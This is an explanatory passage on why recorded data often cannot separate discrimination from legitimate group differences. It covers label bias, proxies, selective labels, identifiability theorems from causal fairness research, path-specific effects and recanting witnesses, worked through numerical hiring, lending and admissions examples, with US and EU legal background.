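# When knowing the protected attribute is not enough to separate discrimination from legitimate signal in data

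## How discrimination and legitimate differences mix in one dataset

In the statistical study of decisions, discrimination means treating people worse because they belong to a group, such as a race or sex. Researchers, regulators and courts look for it in records of who applied, who got the job or loan, and what supervisors wrote about employees. These records usually show a gap between groups. Both discrimination and real differences in factors that a decision-maker may lawfully consider can produce such a gap. Recording each person's race or sex is often not enough to tell these two causes apart.

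Suppose a firm's supervisors rate employees out of 100, and the ratings for group 0 are accurate. Ratings average 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and the dataset records each employee's group. If the two groups perform equally well, supervisors have marked group 1 down by 10 points. If group 1 performs 10 points worse, its ratings are also accurate and contain no discrimination. More generally, if supervisors mark group 1 down by d points, its true average is 60 + d and the legitimate difference is 10 − d. The recorded averages are 70 and 60 for any d from 0 to 10.

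The size of d can determine whether a particular person should be promoted. Suppose the firm promotes anyone whose true performance is at least 65, and supervisors took the same d points off the rating of everyone in group 1. A group 1 candidate rated 60 has a true performance of 60 + d, so she qualifies only if d is at least 5. The firm's file looks the same whether d is 4, in which case it is right to turn her down, or 6, in which case turning her down passes on its supervisors' discrimination.

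Even the range from 0 to 10 depends on assuming that neither part of the gap is negative. Group 1 might be the stronger group, with a true average of 75 that supervisors marked down by 15. Or supervisors could have been lenient towards it by 5 points, so that d is −5 and the true average is 55. Many people would find one or the other far-fetched, but they would be basing that judgment on something other than the ratings.

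### Terms and a small graph

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not unfairly depend. The term comes from law, and *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) points out that the list of protected attributes varies between countries and between domains such as housing and hiring. A legitimate variable is one that the decision-maker is entitled to use even if it differs between groups. Whether a variable is legitimate is a judgement that cannot be calculated from the data. A proxy is a variable that stands in for the protected attribute and therefore should not influence the decision. The usual example is a postcode in a segregated city. The recorded outcome, Y, is the decision or result in the data that a rule is trained to predict. In the firm above, Y is the rating, and the data does not include performance itself. A decision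 rule is any fixed way, human or machine-learned, of turning a person's data into a decision or score.

Much of the argument over which differences are fair concerns how one variable affects another, and a causal graph is a way of writing that down: a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, draw one for admissions to the University of California, Berkeley:

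```
gender ───→ department ───→ admission
gender ───────────────────→ admission
```

Department is a mediator because gender affects which department people apply to, and the department affects their chance of getting in. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, yet within departments the rates were roughly equal. Most of the gap therefore came from men and women applying to different departments. That part of the gap is legitimate if the university may let departments differ in how hard they are to enter. Someone who thinks schools or professors steered women towards departments that admit few people will accept this less readily, and the admissions data can't show whether that steering happened.

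A confounder, which is a common cause of two variables, can hide discrimination as well as imitate it. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a system for firing teachers, where the protected attribute is the level of a teacher's class at the start of the year. The system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes and 5.8% of those with high-level classes, which looks fair. But the school's neighbourhood affects both the level of the class and the chance of dismissal. Holding the mix of neighbourhoods the same for both groups changes the rates to 13% for low-level classes and 4.4% for high-level ones. All of that difference comes from high-income neighbourhoods, where a teacher with a low-level class has a 25% chance of being fired. Few teachers there have such classes, so their high dismissal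 rate has little effect on the raw rates.

The 13% is the share of teachers the system would fire in a hypothetical where every class started low. A counterfactual goes further and concerns the same individual under different circumstances, such as whether a white applicant whom the firm hired would still have got the job had he been non-white. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), social scientists, computer scientists and American courts all rely on some version of this idea, although it is hard to state precisely even for people who agree on why race or gender deserves protection. Part of the difficulty is deciding what else about a person should change when race does.

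A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022) explain in *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions* that many causal models could have generated a given dataset, and an identifiable quantity takes the same value in all of them. The markdown d is not identifiable because its value differs among these models. Rating another million employees would make the averages of 70 and 60 more precise but would not help determine d. Plečko and Bareinboim make the general claim, which has a formal proof, that statistical measures alone cannot tell causal mechanisms apart even with unlimited data.

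New information or a new assumption can change this. If the firm measured output directly for a random sample of each group, d would become identifiable. Makhlouf and colleagues report that when no two variables share an unrecorded cause, the records are enough to identify the whole causal effect of the attribute on the outcome. Whether anyone can then divide that effect into fair and unfair parts is a separate, harder question.

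### What the law counts as discrimination

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

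The closest concept in American law to direct discrimination is disparate treatment, which depends on whether a similarly placed person outside the group would have fared better. The two concepts differ somewhat. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) notes that a plaintiff must prove both a discriminatory motive and that the decision-maker used the attribute, though a court can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Supreme Court will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination by a neutral policy must also show disproportionate harm. In that case, a group of parents in Maryland claims that a race-neutral admissions policy was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. The case was originally dismissed because those children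 were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The invented school system, where both rates are 5.8%, is a reason to doubt that equal rates reveal much about whether a policy discriminates.

Disparate impact concerns outcomes and requires no intent to discriminate. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The US Supreme Court accepted that the company had not meant to discriminate but still ruled against it, because it had never shown that either requirement was related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, as Mondaq's *EEOC to close investigations of disparate impact discrimination* recounts. A gap in outcomes does not settle such a claim. According to the Congressional Research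 Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, the plaintiff must first show that a policy causes a substantial adverse effect, which in employment generally means a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's. The employer must then justify the policy. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by proving that a less discriminatory policy would meet the same need.

The employer's justification is called business necessity. In Griggs the Court required a "manifest relationship to the employment in question". In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank (1988) a plurality of the Supreme Court thought employers would often find this relationship easier to show for supervisors' subjective judgements than for tests, because many jobs call for personal qualities that no standard test measures. The ratings in the firm above are judgements of this kind.

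How strict the test should be is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department listed aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that employers could use under this standard. The opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under a looser test, more variables count as legitimate, so less of the gap in the same data legally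 counts as discrimination.

### Why neither deleting the attribute nor keeping it is enough

Removing race or sex from the data before building a rule does not remove its influence when other variables stand in for it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives a toy example in which a bank's model predicts default from two innocuous-looking variables that are predictive only through their association with marital status. Their predictive power drops to zero once marital status is added to the model. A similar problem arises when a rule is trained on biased outcomes. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives how much of that bias a model learns, which depends on how much its inputs encode group membership. Text from a job application, for example, can encode a good deal about an applicant's sex without mentioning it.

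*Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, says that not knowing the protected attribute may lower the risk of unintentional disparate treatment, but warns that it also makes such treatment harder to detect. If the attribute is deleted, an auditor cannot see who belongs to group 1 and so cannot find the 10-point gap.

So there are good reasons to keep the attribute, but it only gives the auditor the size of the gap, which was never in doubt. A model that predicts ratings from group membership will correctly predict ratings of 60 for group 1. Correcting those ratings requires adding back d, the points lost to discrimination. If some of the gap reflects performance, adding the full 10 points overcorrects. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) describes removing all of a difference, including the part that other attributes explain, as reverse discrimination.

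### Four ways the mixing arises

"Entangled discrimination" is discrimination whose effects on the data are indistinguishable from those of legitimate variables, even when the protected attribute is recorded. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Researchers use several names for these cases, depending on where in the process the mixing happens.

Discrimination and legitimate differences can pass through separate mediators or through the same one. The first case is easier to handle. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a college where race affects admission through the applicant's choice of major, which it treats as a justified difference and calls a "resolving" attribute, and through postcode, which it treats as indirect discrimination and calls a "proxy". The diploma in Griggs is harder to classify. In North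 Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In one case that the EEOC examined, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two the company used. The Court traced such differences to inferior education in segregated schools. For some jobs, a diploma may still indicate that a person can do the work, in which case the same variable reflects both skill and unjust schooling. Causal theorists call a variable a "recanting witness" when a fair and an unfair path both run through it before they diverge.

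The recorded outcome may itself be biased, as in the ratings example. This is usually called label bias, since "label" is the machine-learning word for the outcome that a model learns to predict. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) defines it as a recorded label that is a biased and noisy stand-in for an unobserved fair one, and distinguishes it from measurement bias, which distorts the inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of label bias by switching a share of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative before training. Switching even a small share could noticeably lower the fairness of the resulting models. The damage from label bias was considerably larger than the damage from only making the group scarcer in the data. Unlike the researchers, who knew which labels they had switched, an analyst with the firm's ratings does not know which ones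 are biased.

Legitimate variables may be missing from the data, a problem statisticians call omitted variables or unmeasured confounding. Their absence can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. Berkeley's admissions appear to penalise women by 10 points when the department column is left out, while the invented school system looks even-handed without its neighbourhood column. An auditor who suspects that a relevant variable went unrecorded therefore cannot assume that the measured gap overstates the discrimination, or that it understates it.

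Selection into the data is easy to overlook because it happens before anything is recorded. A bank sees repayment only on loans it granted, and a firm has ratings only for people it hired. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if it was observed and 0 if not. Suppose the firm's recruiters held group 1 to a higher standard. Group 1 hires would then tend to perform better than group 0 hires, perhaps averaging 75 against 70. If their ratings still average 60, they are being marked down by 15 points, more than the entire gap between the groups' recorded ratings.

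## Theory: different causes can produce the same records

The firm's ratings were ambiguous because supervisors might have marked people wrongly, but accurate records can be ambiguous too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two invented populations whose recorded outcomes are all true. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, and in the other it uses only a feature such as wealth. Yet the two populations have the same joint distribution of outcomes, group memberships and scores, meaning that every combination of the three is as common in one population as in the other.

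Their result concerns what they call oblivious tests, which use only those three columns. Outside auditors often have to rely on such tests because the scoring formula and its training data may be secret.

### Two populations with identical records

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. In Scenario I, half the applicants belong to group A = +1 and half to group A = −1. The outcome Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default, with probabilities

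```
P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))
```

This gives a repayment rate of about 88% in group +1 and 12% in group −1. The lender also has a feature X2, perhaps a summary of past financial activity, which equals Y plus standard normal noise.

The best score follows from the log-odds of repayment, which are the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. Group membership alone puts the log-odds at 2a. Learning that X2 has the value x then adds the logarithm of how much likelier that value is for someone who repays than for someone who defaults:

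```
(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x
```

The total is 2(a + x), so no ranking of applicants is more accurate than one by A + X2. If two applicants both have an X2 of 1, the one in group +1 scores 2 and has a 98% chance of repaying, while the one in group −1 scores 0 and has a 50% chance. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems to involve "profiling".

In Scenario II the lender has a different feature, X3, such as wealth on some scale. Within group a, wealth is normally distributed with variance 1, centred on a + 1 for a share 1/(1 + exp(−2a)) of people and on a − 1 for the rest. Repayment depends only on wealth, with P(Y = y | X3 = x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2xy)). Once the lender knows an applicant's wealth, group membership doesn't help predict repayment, so the best score is X3 itself.

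Suppose we generate each dataset by drawing a person's group, then their score, then their outcome. The groups are equally common in both scenarios. In Scenario I, the score of someone in group a is a + Y + noise. For 88% of group +1, Y is 1 and the score is normal around 2, and for the other 12% it is normal around 0. Wealth in Scenario II is constructed to have the same distribution as this score within each group. The log-odds of repayment at a score of r are 2r in both scenarios, for both groups. Since every step matches, the full distributions match, and no number of additional records could distinguish the scenarios.

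Any test that uses only these columns must therefore have the same result in both scenarios. Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues propose, requires people with the same true outcome to have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. In both scenarios, the best score fails this criterion but passes a different test, which requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in each group. Anyone who thinks that only the lender in Scenario I discriminates must conclude that each test is wrong about one of the two lenders.

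Enforcing equalized odds also makes the lender stop using group membership in Scenario I but start using it in Scenario II. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X2 in Scenario I and X3 − A in Scenario II. In Scenario II, an applicant with a wealth of 0 would then score 1 in group −1 and −1 in group +1. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

Access to the features is not enough to solve the problem. A file could contain both X2 and X3, with X3 equal to A + X2 in every row, and either causal story would fit it. An auditor would also have to know what the columns mean and which ones affect which others. The ambiguity does not depend on normal distributions. For any score that makes the best possible use of group membership and other features, knowing group membership as well as the score does not improve the prediction of the outcome. In the three columns, such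 a score is indistinguishable from a single feature that determines the chance of repayment by itself.

Hardt and colleagues also examined a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default found it significantly harder to qualify for loans than other people who would not default. A score that picks up substitutes for race could produce this disparity, but so could one that responds only to people's finances. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness. They also do not treat a passed test as proof of fairness.

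### Agreeing on the legitimate variables does not help

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turns the intuition that Scenario I is unfair and Scenario II is fair into a definition. It calls a variable resolving if the protected attribute affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Many people would count department choice at Berkeley as resolving. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may require language skills, which often depend on country of origin. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if the causal graph has a path of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision that does not pass through a resolving variable.

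```
Scenario I     A ───→ Y ───→ X2 ───→ score
               A ──────────────────→ score

Scenario II    A ───→ wealth ───→ score
                      wealth ───→ Y
```

If wealth is a resolving variable, the score in Scenario II has no unresolved discrimination, because group membership affects it only through wealth. In Scenario I, an arrow goes directly from group membership to the score.

Kilbertus and colleagues consider observational criteria, a wider family of tests than the oblivious ones because they can use every feature in the data as well as the protected attribute, the outcome and the score. They prove in Theorem 1 that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when analysts have already specified which variables are resolving. The proof uses the two scenarios, which produce the same records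 even though the score exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

The theorem also covers the best score that satisfies equalized odds. Suppose the true outcome is a resolving variable, so people who repay may fairly score higher than people who default. Then X2 is acceptable in Scenario I, since group membership affects it only through repayment. In Scenario II the same numbers are X3 − A, which uses group membership directly.

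So even if every dispute over which variables are legitimate were settled, including the one over business necessity, some records still could not show whether a decision-maker relied on the legitimate variable or on the protected attribute.

### Exact cancellation and learned scores

The theorem depends on a coincidence, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. In Scenario II, group membership does not help to predict repayment once the score is known, because wealth accounts for the whole connection. The graph for Scenario I does not imply this, since group membership affects both repayment and the score directly. It holds in Scenario I only because the best score gives A exactly the right weight. If the lender used 0.5A + X2 instead, group membership would still help to predict repayment among people with the same score, and the records would differ from those of Scenario II.

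Faithfulness is the assumption that such exact cancellations do not occur. Under this assumption, any independence between two variables in the data results from which arrows the graph contains, not from the sizes of the effects. An analyst who assumes faithfulness can rule out many graphs, though several that imply the same independences may remain. Given only groups, outcomes and best scores, this analyst would see that group membership adds nothing to the score and rule out Scenario I. If the data did come from Scenario I, the analyst would have cleared a lender who uses group membership directly.

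Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, and their own method for removing a proxy's influence relies on such a violation. Suppose speaking another language at home, a proxy for ethnicity, lowers people's results on a written test by 5 points. A predictor with access to home language can add the 5 points back. Home language then affects the prediction both directly and through the test result, and the two effects cancel exactly because the predictor was designed that way.

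Ordinary training for accuracy is another reason to expect violations, because it pushes a score towards using all the information in group membership, the condition that makes Scenario I indistinguishable from Scenario II. Real models only approximate the best score, so some dependence will usually remain. But weak dependence is hard to detect in a limited sample, and an analyst who misses it will draw the same wrong conclusion.

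### Disparity that the decision rates do not show

An employer may have good reasons for only part of a disparity. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, tried to measure that part separately from the rest. They start from a list of critical features, which an employer may weigh heavily even if they create a disparity, such as a coding test for software engineers or the ability to lift weights for firefighters. They call the disparity that these features explain exempt, and the rest non-exempt. The distinction follows the business necessity defence in American law and assumes someone has already drawn up the list.

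They define total disparity counterfactually. It is zero only if changing a person's protected attribute, while keeping unrelated background factors such as ability the same, would never change the decision. Some of this disparity can be masked, meaning that it leaves no trace in the overall decision rates. Their example is a software job advertisement that a company shows to men with high coding scores and to women with low ones. With 100 people of each kind, the numbers who see it are:

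| Coding score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Low | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Half of the men and half of the women see the advertisement, so comparing the overall rates shows no difference. But every woman with a high score would have seen it if she had been a man.

Comparing men and women with the same coding score exposes this rule, but the same comparison can also suggest discrimination where there is none. Suppose the table is the same, but the test reverses the results for women, so that women who can code get low scores and women who cannot code get high ones. The company's rule then corrects the error by showing the advertisement to exactly those people who can code, and sex makes no difference to whether a person of given ability sees it.

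Dutta and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no observational measure of non-exempt disparity can have all six of the properties they want. The proof needs only two of them: the measure should be zero when the protected attribute has no influence on the decision, and positive when there is masked disparity like that in the advertisement. Giving up the other four, which include being zero if every feature is exempt and never rising when an employer exempts more features, would therefore not help. An observational measure can still be useful, but it will either miss some masked disparity or sometimes report disparity that does not exist.

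This example also relies on a coincidence, because it needs exactly half of each sex to be able to code. If 60% could, an accurate test would give high scores to 60% of women and a reversed test would give them to 40%, so the two files would differ. But an auditor can use that difference to identify the test only by assuming that men and women are equally likely to be able to code. If 40% of women can code, an accurate test produces the same file as a reversed test would if 60% could. The auditor of the firm's ratings also did not know whether the groups really perform equally.

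Dutta and colleagues tested several observational measures on simulated advertisements. Because they had written the causal models, they could calculate the true non-exempt disparity. In one simulation, past decisions favoured people whose politics suited a newspaper, but showing an editor's job to some unsuitable people as well masked this bias. Training a neural network with a penalty for unequal output, or for violating equalized odds, barely changed the disparity, but a penalty for dependence on politics among people with similar writing scores reduced it. In another simulation, where past decisions were unbiased, the same kind of penalty responded to disparity that did not exist. This significantly reduced the network's accuracy and slightly increased the true disparity.

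### What a known causal graph changes

These theorems show that no single test works for every process that could have generated the data. An analyst may still be able to tell which scenario applies in a particular case if they have good evidence about how the lender calculates its score and what determines repayment.

With enough causal knowledge, a simple statistical test can be sufficient. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, studied counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Suppose that race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one. Then a predictor of reoffending is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it flags the same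 share of each race. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, counterfactual fairness in admissions also implies demographic parity if there are no unrecorded common causes.

The right fairness test depends on the causal story. Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds if group membership and the true outcome both affect who gets into the dataset. If group membership and the predictors affect it instead, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to people with the same prediction having the same rate of positive outcomes across groups. The lender's best score passed one of these tests and failed the other, so an analyst who assumes the wrong causal story can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

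Their equivalences also rest on strong assumptions. One is that no effects cancel exactly, which may not hold for learned scores. Another is that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", with neither affecting the other. For the firm, this would mean assuming that the two groups perform equally well, which sets the markdown d at 10 before anyone looks at a rating. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) denies that the two criteria are equivalent in general. It points out that different causal models can fit the same observational and experimental data and still imply different sets of counterfactually fair predictors, so even a perfect experiment may not settle a question about individuals.

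Analysts rarely start with a complete graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that most existing methods assume the true graph is known, and describes learning it from data as "notoriously difficult". Its approach groups variables into clusters and learns only how the clusters relate, which takes far fewer statistical tests. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that methods for learning graphs make different assumptions about hidden causes and the form of each relationship, and that the mechanisms relevant to fairness, such as past discrimination or exclusion by institutions, may be absent from the data.

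People who agree on the whole graph can still disagree about whether a disparity counts as discrimination. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, a coding score equals ability plus one point for men, and an aptitude score equals ability alone. An employer who subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score gets 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. The only path from sex to this difference passes through the coding score. If the coding score is resolving, there is no unresolved discrimination under the definition from Kilbertus and colleagues, even though the employer is selecting purely by sex. Dutta and colleagues count the disparity as non-exempt, because the coding score alone reveals much less about a person's sex than the two scores do together.

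## Theory: one variable can carry both merit and bias

Even if everyone agrees on the causal graph and on which of its paths are fair, they still have to work out how much of the gap between the groups comes through the unfair paths. This amount, called a path-specific effect, is not identifiable in some graphs even though the total effect of the protected attribute is, and no experiment can supply the missing information.

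### Following one path at a time

At Berkeley, gender could affect admission directly or through the applicant's choice of department. To isolate the direct path, imagine that a man applies to the department he would choose as a man, but the university treats him as a woman. If A is 0 for men and 1 for women, his outcome is Y(1, M(0)), where M(0) is the department he would choose if A were 0. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical sits inside another. The direct effect is

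```
average of Y(1, M(0)) − average of Y(0)
```

where Y(0) is the outcome when everything follows from A = 0. The part that goes through department is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(1, M(0)). As Shpitser (2012) explains in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, the two parts always add up to the total effect.

In larger graphs, the analyst works backwards from the outcome. Variables that act on the outcome along a chosen path respond as if A were 1, and those that act on it along any other path respond as if A were 0. The same rule then applies to the causes of those variables. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, define the unfair effect this way and train predictors that hold it at zero.

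Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) directly, because the same person would have to be a man when choosing a department and a woman when the university decides. In this graph, though, two separate experiments would be enough. One would set A to 0 and record which departments people choose. The other would set A to 1, assign people to departments and record who gets in. Writing m for a department, the results combine as

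```
P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = sum over m of P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m)
```

The multiplication assumes that the department someone would choose as a man is unrelated to their chance of getting into any given department as a woman. Shpitser points out that nobody can test this assumption, because it links one person's behaviour in two situations that cannot both happen. If the records also include every common cause, they can replace both experiments. The direct effect is then the difference between women's and men's admission rates within each department, averaged with each department weighted by the share of men who applied to it. At Berkeley this would be close to zero, because men and women were admitted at roughly equal rates within departments.

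### When two paths share a variable

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. Call a path active if it is part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure, and blocked if it behaves as though A had stayed at 0. An analyst measuring discrimination therefore makes the unfair paths active and blocks the fair ones. The effect is not identifiable if there is a variable W, other than A itself, such that:

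- an active path leads from A to W;
- an active path leads from W to the outcome;
- a blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it must take its value under A = 1 on one path and its value under A = 0 on the other. If there is no recanting witness, and no two variables share an unrecorded cause, experiments are enough to identify the path-specific effect.

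Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness for anyone isolating the role of the antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so the role of the painkillers is identifiable.

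Field of study can play the same role as pneumonia. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2022) gives an example in which gender affects wages through field of study and sector of work. Field of study affects wages directly and also affects which sector people enter. Someone who accepts that some fields pay more than others, but thinks the sorting of graduates into sectors is unfair, cannot in general measure the unfair part separately.

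The calculation requires each person's W under both values of A. An experiment can set A to 0 for some people and to 1 for others, which gives the distribution of W in each condition but not the share of people who would have W = 1 in both. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that such effects remain unidentifiable even when the data include the shared variable, here W, and the analyst controls for it.

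Avin and colleagues prove this with two models that agree on the result of every possible experiment. In both, W is 1 for two thirds of people under A = 0 and for one third under A = 1. In the first model, everyone's W changes when A changes. In the second, W is 1 for one third of people and 0 for another third, whatever the value of A. They then add an outcome that is 0 only if W, a copy of W and a coin flip are all 0. When one of the two paths from W is active and the other is blocked, the outcome is never 0 in the first model, but it is 0 for one sixth of people in the second.

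Some path-specific effects are easier to study if the cause has separable parts. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) discusses a case in which smoking affects blood pressure through nicotine and affects heart attacks through other components of the smoke. A nicotine-free cigarette would remove the effect through nicotine and leave the other unchanged. Separating the cause in this way does not help with a recanting witness, because both paths begin with the same effect of A on W.

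### A hiring example

Suppose a high school diploma, W, affects hiring in two ways. Studying for it teaches skills the job requires, which everyone accepts as fair. It also puts graduates on a list that alumni pass to the firm's managers, which everyone considers unfair. The list, Z, contains every graduate and nobody else, so it is an exact copy of W. In the whole population, 80% would have a diploma if everyone belonged to group 0, and 50% would if everyone belonged to group 1.

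```
group (A) ───→ diploma (W) ─────────────────→ hired (Y)    fair
               diploma (W) ───→ list (Z) ───→ hired (Y)    unfair
```

The firm hires people only if they have the skills and are on the list. Its records show that it hired every graduate and nobody else, so the total effect of group membership is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Researchers cannot infer the rule from these records because no skilled applicant in them was missing from the list. Suppose researchers have also tested the firm with skilled applicants who were not on the list and unskilled applicants who were, and the firm rejected them all.

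To measure the unfair path alone, start with everyone in group 0 and change only the list. Each person keeps the skills they would have in group 0, but is on the list only if they would have had a diploma in group 1. The firm hires those who would have a diploma in both cases, so the effect is

```
P(W is 1 under both values of A) − 0.8
```

The known percentages allow a range of overlaps. These are the two extremes, per 100 people:

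| Would have a diploma | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| In either group | 30 | 50 |
| Only in group 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Only in group 1 | 20 | 0 |
| In neither group | 0 | 20 |
| **Effect of the unfair path** | **−0.5** | **−0.3** |

Every experiment would have the same result in both columns. The effect could also be anything in between. In larger graphs, analysts can search for such ranges with linear programming.

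Now suppose the firm instead gives applicants a 50% chance of a job for having the skills and another 50% for being on the list. It still hires every graduate and nobody else, so its records look the same as before. But the effect of the unfair path is now 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15, however many people would have a diploma in both groups, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each part.

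The diploma is a recanting witness in both versions. The effect is unknowable in the first because the skills and the list interact, so the value of a place on the list depends on whether the applicant has the skills. The criterion from Avin and colleagues covers graphs in which variables may combine in any way, and they note that linear models can be exceptions. A regression without an interaction term will therefore always produce a single figure for the unfair path. In this example it could give −0.15 and fit the records perfectly. If the firm requires both the skills and the list, the true effect is at least twice as large.

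An extra assumption about the diploma can also produce a single figure. Suppose that anyone who would get a diploma in group 1 would also get one in group 0. The overlap is then 50%, and the effect of the unfair path is exactly −0.3. This kind of assumption is called monotonicity, and Díaz cites an earlier proof that path-specific effects are identifiable under it. The assumption is plausible if group 1 attends worse schools, but it would fail if some people finished school only because of a scholarship reserved for group 1.

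Even with monotonicity, the figure of −0.3 is hard to interpret. It equals the whole gap, but so does the effect of the fair path if the analyst starts with everyone in group 0 and changes only their skills. Losing either the skills or the place on the list is enough to lose the job, so whichever path the analyst changes first accounts for the entire gap. Depending on that order, either all or none of the gap can correctly be attributed to discrimination.

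Another option is to classify the whole diploma as either fair or unfair. Nabi and Benkeser state that the unfair effect is identifiable only if there is no recanting witness, and classifying every path through the diploma the same way removes the witness. The unfair effect is then 0 if the diploma counts as fair and −0.3 if it counts as unfair. Neither figure measures the unfair effect in the original question, where people consider the diploma fair in one respect and unfair in another.

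### Hidden common causes

If the firm deletes the diploma column, leaving only group membership, the list and the hiring decision, no recorded variable is a recanting witness. But the unfair effect is no easier to find, because the diploma is now an unrecorded common cause of being on the list and being hired.

Shpitser extended the criterion to cases like this by looking at whole sets of variables. A district is a set of recorded variables linked by unrecorded common causes, either directly or in a chain. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) defines a district as recanting if an active path and a blocked path each go straight from A to a variable in it. In the firm's reduced file, the list and the hiring decision form a district. Group membership affects the list along the active path and hiring along the blocked path, which now looks like a direct arrow because the diploma is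 missing. The district is therefore recanting, and the effect is not identifiable.

Having no recanting district is necessary but not sufficient to identify the effect from the records. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that meeting this condition lets an analyst express the effect in terms of ordinary experiments. If nobody has run those experiments, the total effect must also be identifiable from the records.

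Hidden common causes do not always prevent identification. In Shpitser's main example, an HIV drug affects survival directly, through its toxicity, and through whether patients keep taking it. A patient's general health is unrecorded and affects both toxicity and survival, so those two variables are in one district. To measure only the path through adherence, an analyst blocks the drug's direct effects on both toxicity and survival. Because both are blocked, the district contains no conflict and does not rule out measuring the effect through adherence.

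Unless A completely determines a recanting witness, leaving the witness out creates a hidden common cause, as it did in the firm's file. A simple graph that omits both the witness and the hidden cause is therefore usually wrong. For this reason, we can also use recanting districts to answer an objection by Gong and Zhu (2021) in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*. They find it strange that recording the witness should make an effect unidentifiable when the effect seems identifiable in the simple graph.

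### Substitutes that use random draws

Since the overlap between a person's two values of W is unknown, several methods replace one of them with a random draw. This breaks the link between the values, so the overlap no longer matters, but it also changes the question being studied.

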